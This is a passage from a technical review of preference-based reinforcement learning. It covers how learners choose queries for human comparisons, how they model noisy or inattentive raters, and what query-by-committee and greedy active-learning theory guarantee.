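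Akrour and colleagues couldn't average over all plausible weights, so they use an approximation. The comparison divides the weights into those that favour the new run and those that favour the old one. They represent each group by a single vector near its centre, which they find with a standard ranking algorithm, and estimate the group's probability from how much room the constraints leave around that vector. In an artificial test with 10 to 100 dimensions, the approximation tracked an estimate from 10,000 sampled weight vectors, though less closely as the number of dimensions grew. On Mountain Car, their learner needed about 15 comparisons to match a method that had started with an expert demonstration.

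The 2012 learner could use EUS too, if it treated closeness to the target as utility. From a given start state, it would look for the two clips that minimize

E[min(d(ξi, θ), d(ξj, θ))],

so that at least one of them is probably close to what the expert wants. It already calculates these distances for EBC. To compare different start states, it would have to subtract this value from the expected distance of the best single clip, since otherwise it would favour states in which all policies behave alike. This rule would inherit the response model's quirk with random targets, where the clip with the lowest expected distance may be one that the target would never produce.

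### Searching for a situation worth showing

QBD and EBC both rely on chance to produce a good query. QBD stops at the first start state that passes its threshold, and EBC can only pick the best of the candidates it has drawn. Sadigh and colleagues instead optimize the trajectories themselves, subject to the dynamics of a simulated car among other moving cars. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) also uses optimization to find an informative query, but it searches the continuous parameters of a controller that keeps a wheeled robot on a path. This makes it unusually close to policy learning. In every experiment, the search did at least as well as scoring a set of sampled candidates by mutual information, without having to score each one.

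*CRED* also searches for the environment in which the comparison takes place. It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learner

1. samples vectors of reward weights from the posterior and keeps a varied subset;
2. computes the best trajectory for each vector in the current environment;
3. scores every pair of trajectories by mutual information and keeps the best pair.

The outer loop looks for the environment whose best pair scores highest. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores found so far, then tries the environment with the highest sum of predicted score and uncertainty bonus. In the three simulated tasks, the learner could change the wind during a moon landing, the positions of objects on a table, or the surfaces of streets along a delivery route.

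Changing the environment can reveal preferences that would otherwise stay hidden. If every route to a customer runs over asphalt, no comparison can show how much the person dislikes asphalt. In simulation, *CRED* ended with correlations between learned and true rewards of 0.998 on the landing task, 0.979 on the table task and 0.906 on the delivery task. Removing either loop made learning slower or less accurate. Random environments also did worse, except on the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive.

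The researchers then asked 25 people to answer six queries per task with each of three methods. They told participants what to prefer, such as keeping a coffee cup away from electronics, so there was a true reward to compare with. On the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 for *CRED*, 0.75 for random trajectories in random environments, and 0.51 for a method that always acted on its average belief. The difference between *CRED* and the random method on this task was not statistically significant. On the delivery task, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38, in the same order. The main drawback of *CRED* is computation, since the learner has to solve several control problems for every environment it tries.

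Only part of this applies to a posterior over policies, because answers from one environment can mislead the learner about another. But a policy already covers every start state in its own environment, so the 2012 learner could safely search over start states in an outer loop. For the two car policies at the start of this section, such a search would soon find the states in which the car is rolling left.

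## Noisy and mistaken answers

A learner that asks few questions relies heavily on each answer, and people sometimes answer wrongly. Wilson and colleagues model these mistakes by adding Gaussian noise to the expert's comparison, so mistakes are more likely when the two clips are about equally far from the target policy's behaviour. They set the noise scale σr to 1 in all four tasks rather than having the learner estimate it from the answers. The expert must pick one clip and can't say that the two are equally good or impossible to compare.

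### Longer clips, fewer assumed mistakes

Even with a fixed noise scale, the expert's error rate varies with clip length, because the dissimilarity is a sum over the steps of a clip. Suppose one clip stays closer to the target's behaviour than the other by an average of 0.1 per step. Over ten steps the gap adds up to 1, and the probit formula gives the expert an 84 percent chance of picking the closer clip. Over the bicycle's 300 steps the gap is 30, and the chance of a mistake is less than one in 10^197. The table shows the chance of a correct answer for three sizes of gap.

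| Average gap per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 51% | 52% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 54% | 58% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 98% | practically 100% |

The middle column matters for Cart-Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, because Wilson and colleagues give the task's clip length as 10 steps in the text and 20 in a figure caption.

People may well judge longer clips more reliably, but not to this degree. Even if the expert made an independent error at each step, so that the noise scale grew with the square root of the clip length K, a gap that gives 84 percent correct answers at ten steps would give only about one mistake in 46 million answers at 300 steps. To keep the error rate the same at every length, the designer would have to make σr proportional to K, or average the distances over the steps, as An and colleagues do in their method.

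This near-certainty is harmful when a real person makes a mistake. Suppose the expert answers one question wrongly about a 300-step pair with a gap of 30. The true target assigned almost no probability to that answer, so its likelihood falls far below that of a useless candidate that assigns even odds to every answer. It would take about 650 correct answers to similar questions to make up the difference. With ten-step clips and a gap of 1, three correct answers are enough. The 2012 experiments could not reveal this problem because the synthetic expert drew its answers from the same response model and would practically never make such a mistake.

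### Allowing for slips

Christiano and colleagues limit the damage by assuming a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. Their reason is that people have a constant probability of making an error, which does not fall to zero however different the clips are. With the same allowance, the 2012 likelihood would become

P(ξi preferred | θ) = 0.9 Φ(f*/σr) + 0.05.

Every answer now has a probability of at least 5 percent under every candidate. In the example with a gap of 30, the true target catches up after four correct answers instead of 650.

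The allowance for mistaken answers can make Hybrid Monte Carlo sampling harder, because it shrinks the log-likelihood gradient from answers that a candidate policy explains badly. At z = −2, the gradient with respect to z falls from 2.37 to 0.69, and by z = −5 it is almost zero. This keeps a mistaken answer from moving the sampler away from good policies, but correct answers also give the sampler almost no direction when it starts among bad policies, which is a real risk with 300-step clips.

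### How often people make mistakes

Assuming that 10 percent of answers are random implies a 5 percent error rate on easy questions, since half of the random answers are right by chance. That is at the low end of measured rates. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports mistake rates between 5 and 10 percent when people compared clips of Atari games. In simulations, errors at that rate made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

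Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with those of a program that always chose the clip with more reward. On the simulated robots, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on one task where they were better because the raters had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright. On most Atari games, the program often got similar results with 40 percent fewer answers. Human mistakes may explain the gap, but so may differences in the contractors' standards. The contractors also worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate their answers on a narrow range of situations.

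Evidence also suggests that people make more mistakes on close calls. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of clips from simulated robot tasks, with instructions such as to prefer the robot that runs faster. People chose the clip with the higher true reward less often when the two clips' rewards were closer. A realistic error model probably needs both a curve that makes errors more likely on close calls and a constant rate of slips.

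In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared human answers with the task's reward for a simulated hand that manipulates a pen, the task on which An and colleagues had their largest gain. The answers contradicted the reward 60 percent of the time in one dataset and 55 percent in another. Yang and colleagues call this noise, but random answers would contradict the reward only half the time, so the raters were probably judging something the reward does not measure rather than making mistakes. The 2012 model cannot represent this with any value of σr, because it always gives the clip closer to the target at least an even chance of being chosen.

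Asking people the same question twice makes it possible to estimate how often they make mistakes without knowing their true reward. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions and judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply 68 percent of the time. Agreement was 74 percent when they had first called one reply much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. If every answer has the same chance p of matching the person's settled preference, and errors are independent, the two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68 percent then implies that p is 0.8, or one mistake in five answers. The true error rate may be lower, because people could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as disagreement.

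*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found similar instability in scores. In PRISM, one of the datasets it examines, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. Some of those differences may be justified, because the prompts were similar but not identical. Both studies used text, and people may be more consistent when they judge whether a bicycle is wobbling.

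Researchers who simulate human raters now include several kinds of error. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts five from the B-Pref benchmark: inconsistent choices, short-sighted judgement, accidental mistakes, skipped questions and answers of "equal". Its harsher setting flips 20 percent of the answers to simulate accidental mistakes. The 2012 model covers only inconsistent choices.

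### An expert of unknown reliability

Instead of fixing the error rate in advance, a learner can treat it as unknown. Akrour and colleagues did this in *Interactive Robot Education*, the year after the 2012 method appeared. As in *APRIL*, the utility of a run is a weighted sum w·u, where u here describes the time spent in each state, with later steps counting less. The learner keeps a posterior over the weights w. For two runs, let z = w·(u − u′) be the difference in utility. The expert's chance of preferring the first run rises in a straight line, or ramp:

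P(first preferred | w, δ) = 1/2 + z/(2δ) if |z| < δ.

If z is δ or more, the expert always picks the first run, and if z is −δ or less, always the second. The width δ plays the role of the noise scale. The learner does not know δ, and assumes only that it lies somewhere between 0 and a maximum M, with every value equally likely. Averaging the ramp over all these widths gives

P(first preferred | w) = 1/2 + (z/(2M)) × (1 + log(M/|z|)) for |z| < M.

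The resulting curve is close to the Gaussian one. It gives the better run a 67 percent chance of being preferred when the difference is a tenth of M, 80 percent at a quarter of M, and 92 percent at half of M.

Akrour and colleagues draw a new δ for each answer. They argue that with a single δ for the whole session, one unusually large mistake could prevent the learner from finding an otherwise consistent set of preferences. A new δ each time also suits an expert whose understanding of the task changes, but it can slow learning when the expert is steady.

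Unlike the Gaussian model, their model gives the true weights probability zero if the expert wrongly ranks two runs whose utilities differ by M or more, and no later answer can restore them. The designer therefore has to choose M carefully, although M is easier to interpret than σr because it is in the same units as utility.

The ramp also let them calculate how much noise can cost their rule for choosing queries. The rule looks for the pair with the highest expected utility of selection, which is also the most valuable query if the expert never errs. With noise, the expert sometimes picks the worse run. The expected loss from that is the difference in utility times the chance of a mistake:

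z × (1 − P(first preferred | w)), for z > 0.

The expert often errs when the runs are nearly equal, but little is lost. A large loss would require a mistake between very different runs, which almost never happens. The expected loss is greatest in between, at z = 0.28M, where the expert errs 18 percent of the time and this loss is 0.051M, about M/19.64. Since this bound holds for every w, it also holds for the average over the posterior. The pair with the highest expected utility of selection is therefore at most M/19.64 worse than the most valuable pair.

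To compute a query's value exactly, the learner would have to solve two control problems for every pair of runs it considers. Because the bound on the loss from noise is so small, the learner can search as if the expert made no mistakes, and account for noise only when it updates the posterior. The same calculation for Gaussian noise gives a maximum loss of about 0.17σr. But the bound applies to one query at a time, so it can't be used to work out how many extra questions the learner will need to ask a careless expert.

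### Teaching a small robot

Akrour and colleagues tried their method on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It had to drive up to a stationary robot with its lights on. The program used the camera image to determine which of 16 states the e-puck was in: five distances combined with three directions, plus one state for when the other robot was out of sight. A policy assigned one of five movements to each state, so there were about 150 billion possible policies. The learner also had a table of how likely each movement was to lead from one state to another.

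After each run of 80 time steps, the expert touched the sensors at the front of the robot if the run was better than the best so far, or those at the back if it was worse. The researchers themselves acted as the experts. In all five sessions, the robot had learned to reach its goal after five answers.

In one session, the expert made a mistake in the third answer, preferring a run in which the robot spent much less time at the goal. The learner then gave its highest weight to the state in which the other robot was out of sight, which misdirected its policy. It recovered after the next answer. This session provides direct evidence, which the 2012 experiments could not, that a learner of this kind can recover from a real human mistake. But it covers a single mistake on a small task, and the researchers report no session without the noise model, so the recovery may not be due to that model.

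### How low expectations lead to mistakes

A second experiment tested what happens when the learner misjudges how reliable the expert is. A simulated robot started in the middle of a grid of 25 squares and had to reach one corner. It could move in four directions or stay put, and half of its attempts to move failed. The corner had the highest utility, and squares further away had less. A program acted as the expert, answering queries with mistakes that followed the ramp model with maximum width M_E. The learner assumed a maximum width of M_A. Both widths were set to 1/4, 1/2 or 1, and M_A was never smaller than M_E, so the learner either judged the expert correctly or thought it less reliable than it was. Akrour and colleagues ran each of the six combinations 21 times, with up to 60 answers per run.

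The expert's true reliability had the most effect on how fast the robot learned. A learner that greatly underestimated a good expert (M_E = 1/4, M_A = 1) still learned faster than one that correctly judged a mediocre expert (M_E = M_A = 1/2). Surprisingly, with M_E fixed at 1/4, the expert made more mistakes when the learner assumed M_A = 1 than when it assumed M_A = 1/4, although the same program answered the queries in both cases.

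The learner's assumption about the expert's reliability affects which questions it asks. Suppose two runs differ in utility by 0.25. The expert with M_E = 1/4 never gets this comparison wrong, but a learner that assumes a width of up to 1 treats the answer as only 80 percent reliable. It changes its beliefs too little, so its next runs are not much better than the last ones. Poor runs tend to have similar utilities, so the expert makes more mistakes when comparing them. When the learner treats a good expert's answers as reliable, its runs improve quickly and become easier to compare, so the expert makes fewer mistakes. The effect is strongest at the start of training, when all the runs are poor.

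The experiment did not include a learner that overestimates the expert's reliability, which can be a worse error. If the expert's width can be as large as 1 but the learner assumes at most 1/4, the expert errs 17 percent of the time on two runs that differ by 0.3, and each mistake permanently rules out the true weights. With σr = 1, the 2012 model may underestimate the expert's reliability on short clips with small distances and overestimate it on clips of 300 steps.

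The 2012 learner could estimate σr along with the policy by giving σr a prior and sampling it together with θ. Answers that contradict an otherwise good policy would then raise the estimate of σr. This would add little computation, because the simulated distances do not depend on σr and the learner could try new values of it without new simulations. Bıyık and colleagues describe a similar extension for reward learning, in which the learner does not know the parameters of the person's choice model and averages over them when choosing a query.

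### Questions that people can answer

A learner can also prevent mistakes by avoiding questions that are hard to answer. Wilson and colleagues list this as a benefit of Query by Disagreement, but clips that look different can still be about equally good, and so hard to choose between.

Mu and colleagues show that ensemble variance tends to select such pairs. Suppose two reward models estimate the difference in reward between two clips, and one is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1. If the true difference is 0, they predict probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 that the first clip is preferred. If the true difference is 4, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95. The same errors cause much more disagreement when the clips are equally good. Expected Belief Change would favour the equally good pair for the same reason, scoring it 0.46 and the other pair 0.04.

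One remedy for queries whose clips are hard to tell apart is to train the robot beforehand, without any reward, to perform a variety of distinct behaviours. The learner then scores each pair of behaviours by ensemble variance and by the estimated difference in their rewards. In tests of this rule, a program answered the queries, choosing at random when two clips had nearly the same total reward. On four simulated walking and running tasks, the program could tell the clips apart in 29 to 48 percent of the queries chosen by the rule, compared with 24 to 36 percent of those chosen by ensemble variance alone. People also answered the rule's queries more accurately.

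Bıyık and colleagues argue that mutual information already favours easy questions, because a question scores lower if the person would be unsure of the answer. In the example with a true difference of 0, the near tie yields 0.16 bits. A pair for which one candidate predicts a difference of 4 and another −4 yields 0.87 bits, because the person would find it easy whichever candidate is right. As the candidates become more alike, though, such pairs run out and only harder questions remain.

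A user study compared questions chosen by mutual information with questions chosen by volume removal. It involved 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions of each kind, in random order, and rated how easy each one was. People found the mutual information questions significantly easier on all three tasks. On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. The comparison somewhat favours mutual information, because volume removal gives its highest score to two identical clips. In simulations that also included random questions, mutual information led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random choice.

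Any such rule depends on the response model to predict which questions are hard. With 300-step clips and σr = 1, the 2012 model predicts 99.9 percent correct answers for a gap of only 0.01 per step. It therefore rates the question as easy, so neither mutual information nor Expected Belief Change would lead the learner to avoid it.

### When the clips are equally good

Sometimes the honest answer is that neither clip is better. Christiano and colleagues let people say so. They count an answer of "equal" as half a vote for each clip, and discard pairs that the person cannot compare. Bıyık and colleagues build the option into the choice model. For a difference in reward of r between the first clip and the second,

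P(first) = 1/(1 + exp(δ − r)), P(second) = 1/(1 + exp(δ + r)),

and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". Here δ is the smallest difference that the person can perceive. With δ = 1, the chance of "about equal" is 46 percent when r is 0 and 10 percent when r is 3.

The "about equal" option gives the learner evidence that a forced choice can miss. Suppose one candidate predicts r = 0, another predicts r = 3, and the person sees no difference between the clips. An answer of "about equal" favours the first candidate by more than four to one. A person who has to choose will pick the first clip half of the time, and that answer wrongly favours the r = 3 candidate by almost two to one. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, the option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

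The 2012 model could also include an "equal" answer. The expert would choose ξi with probability Φ((f* − δ)/σr) and ξj with probability Φ((−f* − δ)/σr), and would otherwise answer "equal". The learner could use these answers without further simulation.

### What the person pays attention to

People sometimes answer wrongly because they overlook part of what a clip shows. Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee past someone. In clip A it keeps further away from the person than in clip B, which adds 1 to the reward, but it also tilts the cup, which subtracts 2. Under the usual logistic model, a viewer who notices both differences will choose clip A only 27 percent of the time, while a viewer who notices only the distance will choose it 73 percent of the time. A learner that assumes viewers notice everything will treat the inattentive viewer's choice of clip A as evidence that tilting the cup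 hardly matters.

*Asking Smarter Questions* adds attention to the response model. Each feature l of a clip gets an attention weight β_l, and the probability of choosing clip A is

P(A preferred | w) = logistic(Σ_l β_l w_l (φ_l(A) − φ_l(B))),

where φ_l is the value of the feature and w_l is how much the person cares about it. A weight of zero means that the person ignored the feature. The learner does not infer these weights from the answers. Instead, it tells the person which features it is unsure about, asks them to concentrate on those, and sets the other weights to zero.

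In a study with 12 people and the simulated coffee robot, these instructions significantly improved the reward that the robot learned from ten questions per task. Participants also found the questions easier and reported a lower workload. But they did not significantly prefer having the instructions, and some disliked having to ignore the other goals. The researchers gave the learner the correct list of features to ask about, so the study does not show what happens when that list is wrong.

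In simulations where only one feature was uncertain, the instructions helped for the first few questions and then made the learned reward worse. Answers about one feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others, so the learner eventually gave it too much weight. The researchers suggest having the person consider more features as the uncertain ones become clearer, but have not tested this.

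In the 2012 model, attention weights would go in the distance between trajectories, one for each state variable and one for the actions. The action weight could be zero, since an onlooker often can't see the actions. Christiano and colleagues made a similar change to their robot tasks. They removed the standard rewards' penalties for strong forces at the joints because a person watching the clips can't see those forces.

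## What query-selection theory guarantees

Wilson and colleagues do not prove that either of their selection rules works. One rule, Query by Disagreement (QBD), asks about start states where two sampled policies behave differently. To support it, they point to query by committee, the older method it adapts, which they say "has theoretical guarantees on its efficiency". Those guarantees are strong, but they apply to a learner that sorts examples into two classes and always gets a correct answer. Whether they extend to trajectory queries depends on which assumptions the proofs require.

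### A guessing game

The simplest case is a game that Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky analysed in *Query by Committee* (1992). The target is a number between 0 and 1. The learner names a number, and a teacher truthfully says whether the target is higher or lower. The answers confine the target to an interval in which every value is equally likely. The learner then guesses the target by drawing a value at random from that interval. On average, the chance that this guess puts a random number between 0 and 1 on the wrong side of the target is a third of the interval's length.

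If the learner asks about random numbers, most of them soon fall outside the interval, where it already knows the answer. Its expected error after n answers is 2/(3(n + 2)), which is 5.6 percent after ten. If it always asks about the midpoint, its error after ten answers is 0.03 percent. A committee of two comes close to this without calculating a midpoint. The learner draws two values from the interval, generates random numbers until one falls between them, and asks about that number. Each answer then yields an average of 0.82 of a possible 1 bit, and the typical error after ten answers is about 0.1 percent.

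Seung and colleagues found the same pattern for the *perceptron*, a rule that labels an example positive when a weighted sum of its features is positive. With random examples, the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while with a committee it eventually falls exponentially. When there are few answers per weight, a committee of two does hardly better than random examples. The number of examples the learner has to look through to find one that splits the committee also grows in inverse proportion to the learner's error.

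### Why the error falls exponentially

Seung and colleagues had used an approximate technique from statistical physics, but Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) gave a rigorous proof in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*. Their learner sees a stream of random examples from the same distribution it will be tested on, and asks for a label only if two rules from its posterior disagree. The target comes from a known prior, and the labels are always correct.

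The theorem has two further conditions. The class of rules must have a finite *VC dimension* d, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. And each query must be expected to yield at least g bits, whatever the earlier answers were. Then, with probability 1 − δ, the learner's error is below ε after at most

(10(d + 1)/g) × ln(4m/δ)

answers, where m, the number of examples it looks through, grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. The proof runs as follows.

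1. A class with VC dimension d can label m examples in at most (em/d)^d ways, where e is 2.718. The labels of all m examples therefore contain at most d log₂(em/d) bits, so the total grows more and more slowly as m increases.
2. The queries yield at least g bits each on average, so their information grows in proportion to their number.
3. The queries are some of the m examples and can't contain more information than all of them together. The number of queries can therefore grow only with the logarithm of m, and the gaps between queries get longer.
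4. Given the answers, the target has the same distribution as a draw from the posterior. The chance that two draws disagree about a random example is therefore the chance that one draw is wrong about it. Long gaps between queries mean that disagreements are rare, and so are errors.

The hard part is showing that g does not shrink towards zero. Freund and colleagues prove a lower bound of 0.672 bits, in any number of dimensions, for a problem they call parallel planes. The target is an unknown point w in a ball, and each question is whether w·x is at least t, for a given direction x and offset t. This is close to a preference query. If an expert always prefers whichever of two points is closer to an ideal point, the answer reveals which side of the plane midway between them contains the ideal point.

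With eight dimensions and δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees an error below 5 percent after about 2,760 answers and below 0.5 percent after about 3,100. The tenfold improvement takes only about 340 more answers because the error bound falls exponentially, but even the first figure is far above the 50 or so answers needed for the car. The theorem is therefore much more useful for describing the rate of learning than for predicting how many questions a person would have to answer.

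For perceptrons the bound is weaker. The learner must first use unselected examples to confine the target to a cone in which every candidate's direction has a cosine above α with the cone's axis. The guaranteed information per query in d dimensions is then 0.672 × α^(5d), even if the prior and the examples are uniform. With α = 0.9 this is 0.01 bits in eight dimensions and about 10^−23 bits in 100. In 1997 Freund and colleagues still listed classes other than perceptrons as an open question, although an earlier version of the work, *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (1992), stated the result for "thresholded smooth functions". Those seem closer to clip comparisons, where a noiseless expert's answer depends on whether f*, the difference in distance to the target, is above zero.

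They also show that asking informative questions does not guarantee low error. Suppose a learner must find two unknown thresholds, each of which applies to half of the test examples. If it asks only about the first threshold, it can gain a full bit from every answer. After 20 answers it has ruled out all but a millionth of the possibilities, yet its error is about 17 percent because it has learned nothing about the second threshold. Query by committee avoids this problem by drawing its questions from the test distribution.

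### Greedy questions

Other results cover a learner that has a finite list of candidates and always chooses the question that looks best at the moment. In *generalized binary search*, this is the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. Identifying one of N candidates takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no answers, or 20 for a million candidates. But if each question can only confirm or exclude a single candidate, even the best learner needs about N/2 questions on average.

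*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives two conditions that together rule this out. First, any question must be reachable from any other through a series of questions, with at most k candidates changing their answer at each step. Second, some mix of questions must split every candidate's answers about equally between yes and no. In the best case, where k is 1 and the balance is perfect, generalized binary search identifies one of a million candidates in at most 35 questions.

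*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) discusses a bound that needs no such structure. On average, generalized binary search needs at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible strategy, where p is the prior probability of the least likely candidate. For a million equally likely candidates, the factor is 14.8. The proof relies on *adaptive submodularity*, which means that the expected benefit of a question never increases as other answers come in, so a greedy learner loses little by not planning ahead. This bound covers a whole sequence of questions, unlike Akrour and colleagues' bound of about M/19.6 on the loss from noise, which covers one question at a time.

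The bound holds only if the answers are correct and the goal is to identify the exact candidate. If several candidates lead to the same decision, generalized binary search can waste questions on telling them apart. In one example, the learner only has to decide whether the target is candidate n, and there is one question for each candidate. Asking about candidate n is enough, but generalized binary search scores all the questions equally and needs n/2 of them on average. Golovin and colleagues show that two other greedy rules can also do very badly, namely choosing each question to maximize information about the decision and choosing it to maximize the expected improvement in the decision.

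Their alternative, EC², links every pair of candidates that call for different decisions and weights each link by the product of the two candidates' probabilities. Ruling out either candidate cuts the link, and the learner asks the question expected to cut the most weight. Take the four equally likely bicycle policies from earlier, where A and B behave the same way on a normal ride, and C and D share a different behavior. Generalized binary search scores a question about normal riding and one about the extreme tilt equally, since an error-free answer to either rules out two policies. Under EC², the answer about normal riding cuts all the links and the answer about the tilt cuts three quarters of them, so the learner asks about normal riding and stops.

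### Greedy questions with noisy answers

EC² also has a guarantee under noise, but it weakens quickly as the noise becomes more complex. The factor is 2 ln(1/p′) + 1, where p′ is the probability of the least likely combination of a candidate and a pattern of mistakes. With 50 possible questions and an independent 5 percent chance of a mistake on each, the least likely pattern is 50 mistakes, which makes the factor about 300. The guarantee then allows more questions than the 50 that exist. Even asking all 50 would leave some uncertainty, since *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that with noise a learner can't bring its error to zero by running every test.

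Noise can also hurt greedy rules in practice. Golovin and colleagues simulated people choosing between lotteries, and a program had to work out which of four economic theories described each person. The simulated people chose randomly, with probabilities given by a logistic curve, much like the experts in preference models. Generalized binary search and the rule based on improving the decision did significantly worse than random questions. Maximizing information gain did better than random, and a fast approximation to EC² did better still. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain was marginally the best. Because an appealing selection rule can do worse than random queries, the comparison with random queries in the 2012 experiments is important.

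Dasgupta and Tosh (2018), in *Structural query-by-committee*, prove a result for noisy answers that comes closer to the 2012 setting. After each answer, their learner multiplies the probability of every candidate that predicted a different answer by e^(−β), where β controls how harshly it punishes errors. They prove that the probability of the target converges to one if:

- the number of candidates is finite, and the target has some prior probability;
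- the learner filters questions from a fixed distribution that covers all of them;
- on every question, the correct answer is more probable than any other by at least a margin λ, and β is at most λ/2.

The target need not be drawn from the prior. A version for graded predictions replaces the fixed penalty with a loss, such as the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. With that loss, setting β = 1 gives Bayes' rule, but the proof again requires a small β. If the candidates' logistic predictions range from 12 to 88 percent, β can be at most about 0.014, so each answer has at most about a seventieth of the weight it would have under Bayes' rule.

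A simpler argument applies to the exact Bayesian update if the response model is correct. Each answer then raises the logarithm of the target's odds against a rival, on average, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. If the target gives an answer probability 0.841 and the rival gives it 0.309, as in the earlier example, the average increase is 0.61, so moving from even odds to 1,000 to 1 takes about 11 such answers. If the predictions are 0.540 and 0.460, it takes about 540. The learner gets to the truth either way, but the choice of questions determines how many answers it needs.

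### Where trajectory queries differ

The 2012 response model violates Nowak's noise condition and also Dasgupta and Tosh's. Nowak requires the probability of a mistake to stay below a fixed limit less than one half, and Dasgupta and Tosh's margin λ imposes the same requirement. With probit noise, that probability approaches one half as the two clips' distances from the target become equal. The learner can't simply avoid such questions, because which clips are equally close depends on the target it is trying to find.

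A wrong response model is a more serious problem than noise. Dasgupta and Tosh allow for an expert who makes many mistakes, but not for one who favours a particular wrong answer. To the learner, an expert who prefers a car faster than the target is favouring a wrong answer, so more answers make the learner more confident in the wrong policy.

The theorems also assume that questions come from a fixed distribution. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no natural distribution" over trajectory queries. They supply a distribution of start states, but the clips come from policies that the learner samples from its current posterior, so the distribution of possible questions changes after every answer. Rare disagreement then no longer implies low error, because that inference requires the error to be measured on the same distribution the questions came from.

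QBD measures disagreement over behaviour, whereas query by committee measures disagreement over the expert's answer. The two are equivalent if the policies and the environment are deterministic and the expert makes no mistakes. Each of the two sampled policies then predicts that the expert will prefer its own clip, so the predictions differ whenever the clips do. This no longer holds with softmax policies, and a learner that has settled on one highly random policy can keep finding pairs of clips that differ.

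A learner could stay closer to the theory by drawing both clips from the prior, as the random baseline in the 2012 experiments does, and then filtering the pairs. For each pair, it would draw two more policies from the posterior, compute the f* each one predicts, and query the expert with probability proportional to the squared difference between the predictions. Dasgupta and Tosh's graded version selects questions this way. They developed it partly because complex answers often differ in minor details, which would lead a plain committee to ask far too many questions. Late in training, the learner would reject most pairs, which would require more simulation but take none of the expert's time.

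The committee must also consist of exact draws from the posterior, but Hybrid Monte Carlo with simulated distances provides only approximate ones. If the sampler stays around one peak and the target lies in another, the two policies will usually agree and both be wrong. Mistakes in the prior matter less. Freund and colleagues show that if the assumed prior understates the probability of any set of targets by at most a factor of λ, the number of answers needed rises only by an amount proportional to log λ. Wilson and colleagues' Gaussian prior could meet this condition for a population of targets with moderate weights, but it gives very low probability to targets with large weights.

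Even if all these conditions held, the theorems would guarantee only that the learner can predict the expert's answers to random queries with low error, not that its policy is good. The bicycle has to stay up for 30,000 steps, which is as long as 100 clips. If a policy falls in 1 percent of clips, and the falls are independent, it completes only 37 percent of its rides.

### What 25 answers can reveal

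Under any selection rule, a two-way answer carries at most one bit, so n answers can lead the learner to at most 2^n different conclusions. Fixing 12 parameters to one part in ten means picking one of 10^12 combinations, which takes 12 × log₂ 10, or about 40 bits, and so at least 40 answers. At the same precision, the bicycle's 100 parameters require about 332 bits.

Only eight of the acrobot's 12 dimensions affect its behaviour, which lowers the minimum to 27 answers. For the bicycle, 80 of the 100 dimensions matter, and the minimum is 266. Noise raises both minimums. If the expert errs on 16 percent of questions, for example, each answer carries at most 0.37 bits, and learning the acrobot's eight dimensions takes at least 72 answers.

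Wilson and colleagues report that 25 random queries were enough to "identify the target" for the acrobot, but they measured the return of the learned policy. The queries can't have identified θ to a precision of one part in ten, because even 25 perfect answers could distinguish only 34 million of the 10^12 combinations of 12 parameters. A good return can require far fewer bits. If any given policy would perform well enough for one in a thousand of the targets the expert might have in mind, the counting argument requires only ten answers, however many weights the policy has.

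The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how many questions a task needs. Wilson and colleagues remark that good policies "are not rare" among those that start from a nearly balanced bicycle. For the same reason, a good return is weak evidence that the posterior has narrowed down θ, or that it would predict the expert's answers in unfamiliar states.

### Bounds on lost reward

More recent theory for preference-based reinforcement learning concerns reward directly. Its usual measure is *regret*, here the expected reward a policy loses over an episode compared with the best policy. *Cumulative regret* adds up the losses during learning, while *simple regret* counts only the loss of the policy the learner finally returns. Simple regret suits the 2012 method better, because it doesn't matter there how badly the policies in the queries perform.

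Novoseller and colleagues proved an early guarantee for *Dueling Posterior Sampling* (2020). The algorithm keeps posteriors over the environment's dynamics and rewards. In each episode it draws two sets of dynamics and rewards, runs the best policy for each, and receives one comparison of the resulting trajectories. The guarantee concerns long-run cumulative regret and depends on a regression model of how rewards produce preferences.

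In the same year, Xu, Wang and colleagues gave bounds for a finite number of comparisons in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. They present algorithms, with and without a simulator, that find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The expert's answers must be random, with probabilities that depend on the hidden rewards. Noise of this kind helps, because if the expert always prefers the same trajectory of a pair, there may be no single best policy. Suppose three policies earn the following totals, each a third of the time:

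| Policy | Possible totals |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 |

An expert who always prefers the run with the higher total will prefer A's run to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's, each in five out of nine comparisons, even though all three policies earn 5 on average. Unlike a record of wins, answers that also reflect the size of each difference can show that the averages are equal.

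*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, which appeared at a 2026 conference, gives what its authors call the first Bayesian bound on simple regret in this field. It assumes:

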